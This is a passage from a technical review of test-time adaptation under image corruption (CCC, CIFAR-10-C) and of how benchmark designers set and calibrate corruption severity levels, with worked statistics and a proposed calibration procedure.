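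Later papers report lower accuracy for an unadapted ViT-B/16 on CCC-Hard, probably because they use different trained weights or a different selection of images. The figure is 14.8% in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) and 13.4% in *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026). Both also report about 1.3% for ResNet-50, so the ViT is at least ten times as accurate in all three papers.

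### How far newer methods have raised the score

Lim and colleagues reset a model only when it shows signs of collapse. They average the network's raw class scores over a batch, convert the result to probabilities and calculate how concentrated these are on a few classes. If the concentration exceeds its running average, they reset the layers nearest the output, with more layers reset for a larger excess. Another term in the training objective helps recover useful changes lost in a reset.

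ROID is an adaptation method that keeps blending the adapted weights with the original ones. On CCC-Hard, ResNet-50's accuracy was 1.3% without adaptation, 12.5% with ROID alone, 15.4% with ROID plus resets every 1,000 batches, and 22.2% with ROID plus the adaptive resets.

This is stronger evidence than the ViT's score because it shows that ResNet-50 itself can learn to recognise many of these images without any labels for them. However, the researchers chose the method's settings using 5% of a held-out CCC-Hard stream, and comparing settings by accuracy requires labels.

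A fixed reset schedule also suits streams that change at fixed intervals. When Lim and colleagues randomly varied the length of each stage on one CCC-Hard stream, resetting ROID every 1,000 batches no longer improved its accuracy (16.0%, compared with 16.5% without resets). Adaptive resets still raised it to 21.6%.

Newer methods do not always do better on the hardest stream. *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports 51.2% on CCC-Easy and 40.7% on CCC-Medium, both above RDumb, but only 9.4% on CCC-Hard.

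Many methods prevent collapse by pulling the weights back towards the original model. On CCC-Hard this means pulling them towards a model that is wrong almost 99% of the time. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* weakens the pull when the original model's predictions have high entropy. It also compared methods with and without resets, and for the ViT it obtained the opposite result from Lim and colleagues:

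| ViT-B/16 on CCC-Hard | Lim and colleagues | *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring* |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 14.8% | 13.4% |
| ROID | 14.3% | 24.0% |
| ROID with adaptive resets | 28.1% | 16.0% |

A likely reason is that the streams in the second column have 50,000 images each instead of 7.5 million. A model without resets therefore has much less time to collapse, and resets discard progress for little benefit.

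### Where adaptation does harm on CIFAR-10-C

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, looked for the conditions in which adaptation lowers accuracy. They tested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10 at five severities, making 75 conditions of 10,000 images each. They ran the network without adaptation, with new normalisation statistics, with Tent and with their own version of EATA. Each method started from a fresh copy of the network in every condition.

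| Severity | No adaptation | New statistics | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 83.5% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 79.7% |

Tent's average gain grew from 4 points at severity 1 to 25 at severity 5. In the hardest condition, impulse noise at severity 5, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 63.7% with new statistics and to 67.0% with Tent.

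Tent lowered accuracy in 6 of the 75 conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. The other two methods lowered it in the same 6 conditions and in fog at severity 2. These were all mild changes to an image's appearance, and the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate on them. The losses were small. Tent lost 1.14 points at the lowest brightness severity, for example.

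Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that entropy minimisation can overshoot when predictions are already good, and that new statistics are safer in these cases. But new statistics alone lost 0.79 points in that brightness condition, and they did harm in one more condition than Tent did. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from the new statistics. Statistics from a batch of 200 images are less precise than those from the whole training set, which matters when there is little shift to correct. In a separate test on six corruptions, larger batches made new statistics more accurate, which fits this explanation.

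None of the methods collapsed in a stream of 256 batches without resets, but that is a short test. CIFAR-10-C may also be a poor benchmark for detecting collapse, since Press and colleagues found none in 2023 when they ran Tent on its corruptions for 100 million images. The lowest unadapted accuracy in the 75 conditions was 27.1%, well above the chance level of 10%, so the results don't show what happens when a model starts near chance.

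### Strong noise over small and large regions

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, ran Tent on CIFAR-10 images with ten levels of impulse noise, confined to regions of different sizes. When the region was large, Tent's error rose steeply with the noise level and performance eventually collapsed. When the region was small, the error stayed almost constant at all ten levels.

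The experiment tests a theory about images unlike any in the training data. In this theory, two sets of hidden variables generate an image. One set, c, determines the label and stays within the range of the training data. The other, s, controls things such as lighting or background and can move outside that range. The problem is to work out c from a single unfamiliar image.

Kong and colleagues prove two results. The first covers dense shifts, in which s may affect every pixel. A suitable method can identify c if there are finitely many possible values of c and if the distance of s from its training range is at most

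D / (2J),

where D is the smallest gap between images with the correct c and images with any other c, measured at the edge of the training range, and J is the fastest rate at which an image can change as s or c changes. With D = 10 and J = 2, s may move up to 2.5 units outside the range. The image then moves by at most 5 units, half the gap, so another value of c does not become a better explanation.

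The second result covers sparse shifts, in which s affects only a few pixels. The distance of s no longer matters if the remaining pixels determine c and depend on one another as parts of an object do. The theorem excludes damage to essential details, such as removing the top stroke of a 7 so that it looks like a 1.

The noise experiment matches this pattern but is weak support for the theory. The theorems concern a method that fits a model of how images arise, which Tent doesn't do. They also assume that the image always determines c exactly, but strong noise over a whole picture can destroy that information. This loss alone would produce the same curves. Kong and colleagues plotted only Tent's errors in this experiment, so the curves don't show how much of the accuracy came from adaptation.

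The test on artificial data, which follows the theory's assumptions more closely, does not clearly show the contrast between dense and sparse shifts. Under dense shifts, accuracy was 78% at the shortest distance and 72% at the longest. Under sparse shifts, it was 72% and 70%. Each figure comes from 50 runs, with one test point per run, and has a sampling error of about 6 points.

### Why the gain rises and then falls

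Guha Majumdar and Saha's CIFAR-10-C study finds that Tent helps most under the strongest corruption, while Kong and colleagues find that it fails there. The first result measures the gain over an unadapted model, while the second measures the error that remains. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent's accuracy also fell as corruption grew stronger, from 90.9% to 81.4%, but the unadapted network's accuracy fell much faster.

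The gain cannot keep growing indefinitely. With no corruption there is nothing to correct, and when the images contain no label information there is nothing to recover, so the gain must peak somewhere in between. CIFAR-10-C seems to stop before the peak. CCC covers a wider range, and the gains in percentage points show the rise and fall for ResNet-50:

| Network and method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
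|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with RDumb (Press and colleagues) | 15.2 | 21.6 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50 with ROID and adaptive resets (Lim and colleagues) | 17.5 | 25.9 | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 with ROID and adaptive resets (Lim and colleagues) | 6.6 | 11.8 | 13.3 |

The corruption strength at which adaptation helps most depends on the network. The ViT gains most on CCC-Hard, where its unadapted accuracy is close to ResNet-50's on CCC-Medium. With a better adaptation method, gains also start to shrink only at stronger corruption, so a small gain under strong corruption can be due to the method rather than to information missing from the images.

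The pattern may differ in other tasks. *Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale* (AllGhayth, AlOtaibi and AlSubaie, 2026) applied Tent to a network that counts people in drone footage. Tent reduced the average counting error by 35.7 people at severity 1 and by 35.3 at severity 5, although the unadapted error grew from 73.6 to 112.0.

### What unlabelled images can and cannot supply

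Unlabelled images show how a corruption has changed a network's internal signals and which images resemble one another, and having more of them generally helps. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) reports that SAR, an entropy-based method, reached 38% on ImageNet-C after 5,000 images and 51% after 50,000. The longer runs also included more updates, so the extra images may account for only part of the difference.

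Unlabelled images can even help estimate accuracy. In their 2024 study, Press and colleagues adapted a network for 1,000 steps and counted how many of its first 1,000 predictions changed, giving more weight to those that had been confident. Many changes indicate poorly formed clusters and therefore low accuracy. Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 percentage points on average. However, the conversion from changes to accuracy came from other datasets with known labels, and it gives about 76% when no prediction changes. A network that is confidently and consistently wrong would therefore receive a high estimate.

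Entropy has the same weakness when used as a warning sign. In one test, *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* used an original model with permuted class labels, which made it confident but wrong. The method treated this model as reliable and lost its advantage. This is another case of the two-worlds problem. When the black and white squares in that example become red and blue, adaptation can separate the two colours perfectly and still give every square the wrong label.

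Even on an ordinary corruption, runs with similarly low entropy can differ widely in accuracy. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) ran one method twice on images with zoom blur at severity 5, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were 0.247 and 0.241, but the accuracies were 45.1% and 34.6%, respectively.

Settings are therefore hard to choose without labels. In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied Tent's learning rate and number of steps per batch on CIFAR-10-C's Gaussian noise, and Tent's accuracy ranged from 73.7% to 14.5%. They also found that adaptation helps less after some kinds of training that make unadapted networks more robust. Even with the best settings, none of the adaptation methods they tested could handle every common type of shift. The methods did poorly when class frequencies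 changed, or when a feature such as the background no longer went with the same label.

The size of a shift is also a poor predictor of how much harm it does. AllGhayth and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.20 between how far the normalisation statistics had moved from their clean values and how much the counting error increased, though they had just five conditions.

Adaptation cannot recover label information that the corruption has removed. Accuracy after adaptation, like accuracy after retraining, is only a lower bound on the best possible accuracy, so the labels may still be recoverable with labelled examples even if every adaptation method fails. *WISE-ATTA* takes an intermediate approach by letting the model request a limited number of labels during the test, and one label would be enough for the red and blue squares.

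## How benchmark designers set corruption strength

A benchmark can rank models only if their scores differ by more than random variation, and this depends largely on corruption strength. Almost every model succeeds when corruption is very weak (a ceiling effect) and fails when it is very strong (a floor effect), so scores barely differ in either case.

### Scores near chance

LAION-C has 4,368 pictures at each level of each distortion, spread evenly over 16 classes. A model that guesses scores 6.25% on average. The standard error of its score, which is the typical size of a random deviation, is √(0.0625 × 0.9375 / 4,368), or about 0.37 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 0.52 points, so a one-point gap is 1.9 standard errors, just below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. A designer would need about 10,000 pictures per level to have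 an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gap.

Near chance accuracy, a large relative difference in ability also makes only a small difference to the score. If one model recognises 1% of the pictures, another recognises 2%, and both guess among 16 classes on the rest, they score 7.2% and 8.1%.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing that Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, apply to language-model benchmarks, describes this with a formula. A model of ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

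g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(b − θ)),

where g is the accuracy of guessing. The table applies the formula to two models whose abilities differ by 0.5, with 16 classes and 4,368 equally difficult pictures.

| Share the weaker model recognises | Weaker model's accuracy | Stronger model's accuracy | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 53.1% | 64.6% | 11.5 | 11.0 |
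| 5% | 10.9% | 13.7% | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but it is easiest to see about halfway between chance and a perfect score. (Models tested on the same pictures tend to fail on the same ones, so the true standard error of a gap is often somewhat smaller.)

In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) found both effects in a single corruption. They tested three networks that search drone pictures for missing people, and darkened the pictures in three steps. Recall is the share of people found.

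| Detector | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 87.9% | 41.9% | 7.7% | 0% |
| RT-DETR | 88.8% | 26.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| YOLOv11 | 89.1% | 18.4% | 0.7% | 0% |

The detectors are within 1.2 points of each other on clean images, 23.5 points apart at severity 1 and tied at zero at severity 3. Resampling the test images to estimate the uncertainty at severity 3 gives an interval from 0 to 0, because every resample also contains no detections. That interval is too narrow, because a true recall of up to about 0.3% is still plausible after detecting none of 1,097 people, if each person counts as an independent case.

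Larger test sets reduce the noise but not the floor effect. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50,000 images, the standard error of accuracy at chance is 0.014 percentage points. A gap of 0.1 percentage points would be statistically clear, but it amounts to 50 more correct images and is a poor guide to how the models compare under weaker corruption.

### What averaging does

If every model is at chance on one of five corruption levels, a 10-point gap on each of the other four shrinks to 8 points in the average. The sampling error of the average shrinks almost as much, so the ranking is nearly as reliable as before. But the average can mislead readers, because the models look closer together than they are and even a perfect model can't reach 100%. With 16 classes, an unsolvable fifth level limits the average to 81.25%.

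A corruption level that nearly every model solves dilutes the average in the same way. Sampling noise is smaller there (about 0.21 points at 98% accuracy), so a one-point gap is easier to detect than near chance. But a model that halves its error from 2% to 1% gains only one point of accuracy, and a few wrong labels in the test set can hide the improvement.

The highest achievable accuracy can also be far below 100%. If a corruption removes every clue to the label from 40% of the images, good models will score a little above 60%. A designer might mistake this for medium difficulty with plenty of room for improvement.

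### Dividing by AlexNet's error

ImageNet-C's main score adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption by dividing by AlexNet's error. For network f and corruption c,

CE(c) = Σ E_f(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where E is the error rate and both sums run over the severities s from 1 to 5. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions, usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet itself scores 100, and lower is better.

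Because CE sums the errors before dividing, it is an average of the five ratios E_f / E_AlexNet, each weighted by AlexNet's error at that severity. Suppose AlexNet's errors at the five severities are 50%, 65%, 80%, 92% and 99.9%, and a new network halves the first four but is also at chance on the fifth. Its CE would be 50 on the first four severities alone, but the fifth raises it to 63 because it has 26% of the weight and a ratio of 1.

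When AlexNet's error is close to 100%, dividing another network's error by it changes almost nothing. AlexNet's error would be that high on blank images, but also on a corruption that a better network could handle, so the adjustment does not show whether a task is impossible or just too hard for AlexNet.

*CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) adapted the score to networks that count people in crowds, with a network called CSRNet as the reference. Counting error has no upper limit, so CSRNet's error can keep growing as corruption gets stronger, and dividing by it remains informative.

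Ratios can also fail when the denominator is small. Hasan and Peng measure relative degradation by dividing the increase in counting error by the error on clean images. The median clean error across their 26 models is 7.94 people on the ShanghaiTech B dataset and 63.23 on ShanghaiTech A. An extra error of eight people is therefore a degradation of about 100% on ShanghaiTech B and 13% on ShanghaiTech A. For this reason, Hasan and Peng report clean error, corrupted error and relative degradation together.

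### Judgement, reference models and people

ImageNet-C and MNIST-C, a similar benchmark of handwritten digits, use severities that their designers chose by judgement. This method is quick, and a person can see whether a picture still shows a dog. But nobody can check whether level 3 fog is as strong as level 3 noise, and a change that looks severe to people may hardly affect a network.

Continually Changing Corruptions instead sets corruption strength according to the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50. Its difficulty levels have a measurable meaning, but only for that network, as the Vision Transformer's much higher accuracy showed. Strengthening each corruption until ResNet-50 fails also selects settings that are unusually hard for ResNet-50, so a network with different weaknesses will look better for that reason alone.

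Designers can also choose corruption levels that span the range of human performance. However, human thresholds shift with viewing time and practice, and models can still succeed at some levels where people fail.

### Keeping image similarity within a corridor

In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) set the corruption levels before testing any model. They studied networks that score an image for a list of named concepts and then classify it from those scores. Their test has four corruptions from ImageNet-C and six new ones that imitate camera faults, such as dead pixels, missing scan lines and a large patch covering part of the view.

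To calibrate the new corruptions, they compared clean and corrupted versions of 500 images using two measures:

- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, falls as the average squared pixel error grows. A value of 25 decibels means a typical error of about 6% of the brightness range, and 13 decibels means about 22%.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions. It equals 1 for identical images.

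Similarity had to fall at every step and stay within a corridor based on ImageNet-C, from a PSNR near 25 and a high SSIM at severity 1 to a PSNR of 12–14 and an SSIM of 0.30–0.40 at severity 5. On ImageNet, only two of the six new corruptions ended inside both ranges at severity 5. The ImageNet-C corruptions, which Zhang and colleagues left unchanged, differ even more:

| Corruption | PSNR, severity 1 | PSNR, severity 5 | SSIM, severity 5 |
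|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression (ImageNet-C) | 29.0 | 24.7 | 0.71 |
| Motion blur (ImageNet-C) | 23.7 | 18.0 | 0.47 |
| Gaussian noise (ImageNet-C) | 24.5 | 13.4 | 0.17 |
| Fog (ImageNet-C) | 14.4 | 12.2 | 0.47 |
| Dead pixels (new) | 26.2 | 12.8 | 0.30 |
| Covering patch (new) | 24.6 | 11.8 | 0.67 |

Measured by PSNR, JPEG compression at severity 5 changes an image about as much as the covering patch at severity 1, and fog at severity 1 changes it more than motion blur at severity 5.

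Equal similarity would not guarantee equal difficulty either. At severity 5, the three models' accuracy was 5–9% under Gaussian noise and 47–54% with the covering patch, although the patch has the lower PSNR. SSIM ranks these two correctly. But JPEG compression scores as gentler than the patch on both measures, even though all three models were more accurate with the patch than under any other corruption. A patch replaces the pixels it covers but leaves the rest of the image intact, and the uncovered part may be enough to identify the object.

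The order of difficulty also changes with the dataset. On CUB, a dataset of photos of 200 bird species, Gaussian noise was again the hardest corruption for all three models, but fog was the easiest for one model and a regular grid of missing pixels was the easiest for the other two.

### Image statistics that must rise with severity

Vinaykumar and Kamasani, who built the search-and-rescue test, attach a measurable quantity to each of its nine corruptions. For example, average brightness must fall at each higher severity level in the low-light corruption, and contrast must fall in smoke and dust. An automatic check averages this quantity over the same 20 images at every level, and eight corruptions pass. Rain has no suitable statistic, because streaks add sharp edges while the haze added with them blurs edges, so its levels rely on the number of streaks drawn.

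This lets anyone test the order of the levels within a corruption. Vinaykumar and Kamasani do not use the statistics to compare different corruptions, which can have similar contrast but differ greatly in difficulty. At severity 3, smoke and dust have almost the same contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489), yet YOLOv11 found 39.1% of people in smoke and 5.8% in dust. Dust was harder than smoke in all 18 combinations of detector, dataset and severity.

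The same corruption can be harder on one dataset than on another. The length of the motion blur depends on the size of the image. At severity 3, the blur is 100 pixels long on one dataset's large images and 16 pixels long on the other's small ones, although most people in both datasets are between 32 and 96 pixels in size. The detectors found at most 0.3% of people in the dataset with large images and 33–48% in the one with small images.

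Hasan and Peng avoid this problem by scaling some corruptions, including motion blur, to the typical distance between neighbouring heads in each picture. They calibrate others using camera settings, such as exposure, or by comparing them with photographs of real rain and snow. They also review corrupted training images to confirm that the remaining head labels match something visible. Seven of the 23 corruptions can remove people from view, for example by cropping, so Hasan and Peng update the labelled count for those.

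Their levels are still not equally hard across corruptions. Averaged over models, datasets and severities, the increase in counting error ranged from 11.5% for cast shadows to 98.75% for blur in the distant part of the scene.

### Leaving out the strongest level

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki et al., 2026) used ImageNet-C to test methods for removing an unwanted feature, such as blur or noise, from a network's internal representation of an image. It left out severity 5 because corruption at that level often hides the object, "rendering classification impractical".

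Measured accuracy does not support the general claim that severe corruption makes images unrecognisable. At severity 5, the models Zhang and colleagues tested reached at least 5% on ImageNet, or 50 times chance, under every corruption, including the four taken unchanged from ImageNet-C. Press and colleagues measured averages of 18.0% for ResNet-50 and 40.1% for a Vision Transformer on single corruptions at the same severity. Zaigrajew and colleagues used only ten classes, which makes the task easier. Some images may be unrecognisable, but low accuracy under Gaussian noise does not prove it.

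A better reason for caution is their measure of success,

(clean accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy).

The ratio equals 0 if the method restores all the lost accuracy and 1 if it restores none. If strong corruption has destroyed label information, no method can reach 0. Under very weak corruption, the denominator is small and the ratio becomes unstable, so an intermediate corruption strength is preferable.

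The methods still showed a floor effect with severity 5 excluded. On one network, apparently at severity 4, the best method recovered only 7% of the lost accuracy for shot noise and 19% for glass blur (scores of 0.93 and 0.81). Most of the other scores were close to 1, meaning almost no recovery. Milder levels might have separated the methods better.

### Whether to include levels at chance

LAION-C deliberately includes settings where people or a medium-sized Vision Transformer score at chance, which leaves room for better models to score higher. Zhang and colleagues keep their severity 5 "deliberately harsh but above chance" because they want to find out whether corruption damages the image encoder, the concept scores or the final prediction, which they could not tell if all three had collapsed.

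The choice of corruption strength depends partly on whether a benchmark is meant to diagnose current models or to remain useful for future ones. A corruption that reduces current models to chance accuracy leaves future models room to improve only if the task can still be solved. On LAION-C, fine-tuning showed that this room exists for Geometric Shapes, but most of it may not exist for Stickers.

Retraining also helps show whether darkened drone pictures still contain usable information. Vinaykumar and Kamasani fine-tuned the three detectors on pictures darkened to severities 1 and 2. At severity 3, the darkest level, which the training did not include, recall rose from zero to 12.1% for Faster R-CNN, 5.9% for RT-DETR and 18.8% for YOLOv11, so even the darkest pictures contain usable information. YOLOv11 had been the weakest of the three at severities 1 and 2 before fine-tuning, so those rankings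 would not have predicted the ranking at severity 3 afterward.

A corruption level can be solvable without being realistic. After the same training, YOLOv11 found only 4 of the 759 people in 300 real night photographs, up from 2.

If models score at chance on a corruption setting but retraining shows that it can be solved, it makes sense to keep the setting and report its score separately until a method allowed by the rules scores clearly above chance. Including the score in the average before then hides differences between methods without measuring anything new.

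### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

Choosing levels also means choosing how much each degree of difficulty counts. Sun and colleagues formalise this by placing every test item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). The benchmark score is then an average over the distribution of items along this scale, and a different distribution can rank the same models differently. In this invented example, leaving out the strongest level reverses the ranking:

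| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average, all levels | Average, levels 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 54.0% | 65.0% |
| B | 84% | 76% | 60% | 38% | 18% | 55.2% | 64.5% |

Sun and colleagues prove a condition under which such a reversal is impossible. Let D be the gap between two models on the distribution of interest and D′ the gap on the benchmark. Then

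|D′ − D| ≤ L · W.

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, the average distance items would have to move along the scale to turn one into the other. L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes with difficulty. The proof pairs each benchmark item with a target item. Within a pair, the gap differs by at most L times the distance between the two items, and averaging over all pairs gives the bound. If |D| is greater than L · W, the same model ranks first on both distributions.

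In the example, suppose the five levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Dropping the last one gives W = 0.125. The gap between the models changes fastest between levels 3 and 4, where it grows by 8 points over a distance of 0.25, so L = 32. The average gap can change by up to 32 × 0.125 = 4 points. Model B's average lead across all five levels is 1.2 points, so the theorem does not rule out a reversal.

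The theorem limits how reweighting can change a ranking, but it does not show how often rankings change in practice. In one example from image recognition, the two SIN variants swapped places in Shen and colleagues' wider test.

Sun and colleagues recommend a uniform distribution when designers have no information about which difficulties matter. They consider two models whose average gap over the difficulty scale is known but could be concentrated anywhere on it. Only the uniform distribution always preserves the full average gap. For corruptions, this result depends on the scale, because levels spaced evenly by the standard deviation of the noise are not spaced evenly by its variance. Designers therefore need to choose a measure of difficulty before they can define a uniform distribution.

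Their other main theorem concerns gaps in difficulty between neighbouring items. If a model improves only within a range of difficulty that contains no items, its benchmark score stays the same, however often the researchers repeat the test. If the range is wider than the largest gap, it must contain at least one item, and enough repetitions will reveal the improvement. A corruption benchmark with five widely spaced severities could therefore miss progress that occurs only between two of them.

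Sun and colleagues examined 25 language-model benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and other fields. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of models with widely different abilities. In ten benchmarks, the distribution of difficulties was at least 0.10 from uniform, and eight benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10 between neighbouring difficulties. The largest gap, 0.217, was in AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems.

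A language model can help fill such gaps by rewriting existing questions at a chosen difficulty. Adding three such questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21–39%. Designers of corruption benchmarks can fill gaps more easily by choosing an intermediate noise level or blur width.

### A procedure for a new corruption

No single calibration method establishes both that a level can be solved and that it separates models. A designer can combine several checks as follows:

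1. State the purpose and the data that methods may use. If the correct answer depends on what people can see, human recognition sets the upper limit. Otherwise, it is only one source of evidence.
2. Choose a parameter that controls strength, and scale it to the size of the objects if the corruption has a length, as blur does. Produce many closely spaced strengths and confirm that a measurable image statistic changes steadily.
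3. Test several reference models with different designs and training data, without training any of them on the corruption.
4. At each strength, train at least two kinds of network on labelled corrupted images and test them on new pictures with fresh random noise. If accuracy keeps rising with more data, continue before treating a low score as a limit.
5. Test people after practice and with unlimited viewing time.
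6. Set the top level where the best retrained network or the best person is still well above chance.
7. Space the levels so that the reference models' accuracy falls in fairly even steps, and calculate how many pictures are needed to detect the smallest gap of interest.
8. Check learnability separately by running at least one method that uses only the permitted data, such as test-time adaptation if the rules allow unlabelled test images.

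The table applies these steps to an invented corruption with 16 classes, where chance is 6.25%.

| Strength | Weaker reference model | Stronger reference model | People | Best retrained network | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 96% | 95% | 98% | Leave out: too easy |
| 0.2 | 80% | 90% | 93% | 97% | Level 1 |
| 0.3 | 61% | 79% | 88% | 95% | Level 2 |
| 0.4 | 38% | 62% | 76% | 91% | Level 3 |
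| 0.5 | 19% | 41% | 58% | 84% | Level 4 |
| 0.6 | 9% | 20% | 35% | 71% | Level 5 |
| 0.7 | 6% | 8% | 15% | 38% | Report separately |
| 0.8 | 6% | 6% | 7% | 7% | Leave out: no evidence that it can be solved |

The two reference models differ by an average of 11 points over all eight strengths and 17 points over the five chosen levels. Both are close to chance at strength 0.7. The retrained network scores 38% there, which shows that a better model could do well at that strength, but the designer has no such evidence for 0.8.

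Choosing levels that separate these two models may exaggerate the difference between them, so the designer should confirm the spread on models not used to choose the levels. The designer should also publish accuracy at every level alongside the retrained network's score. Other researchers can then choose their own weights for the levels, and add the 0.7 setting to the average once a permitted method scores clearly above chance.
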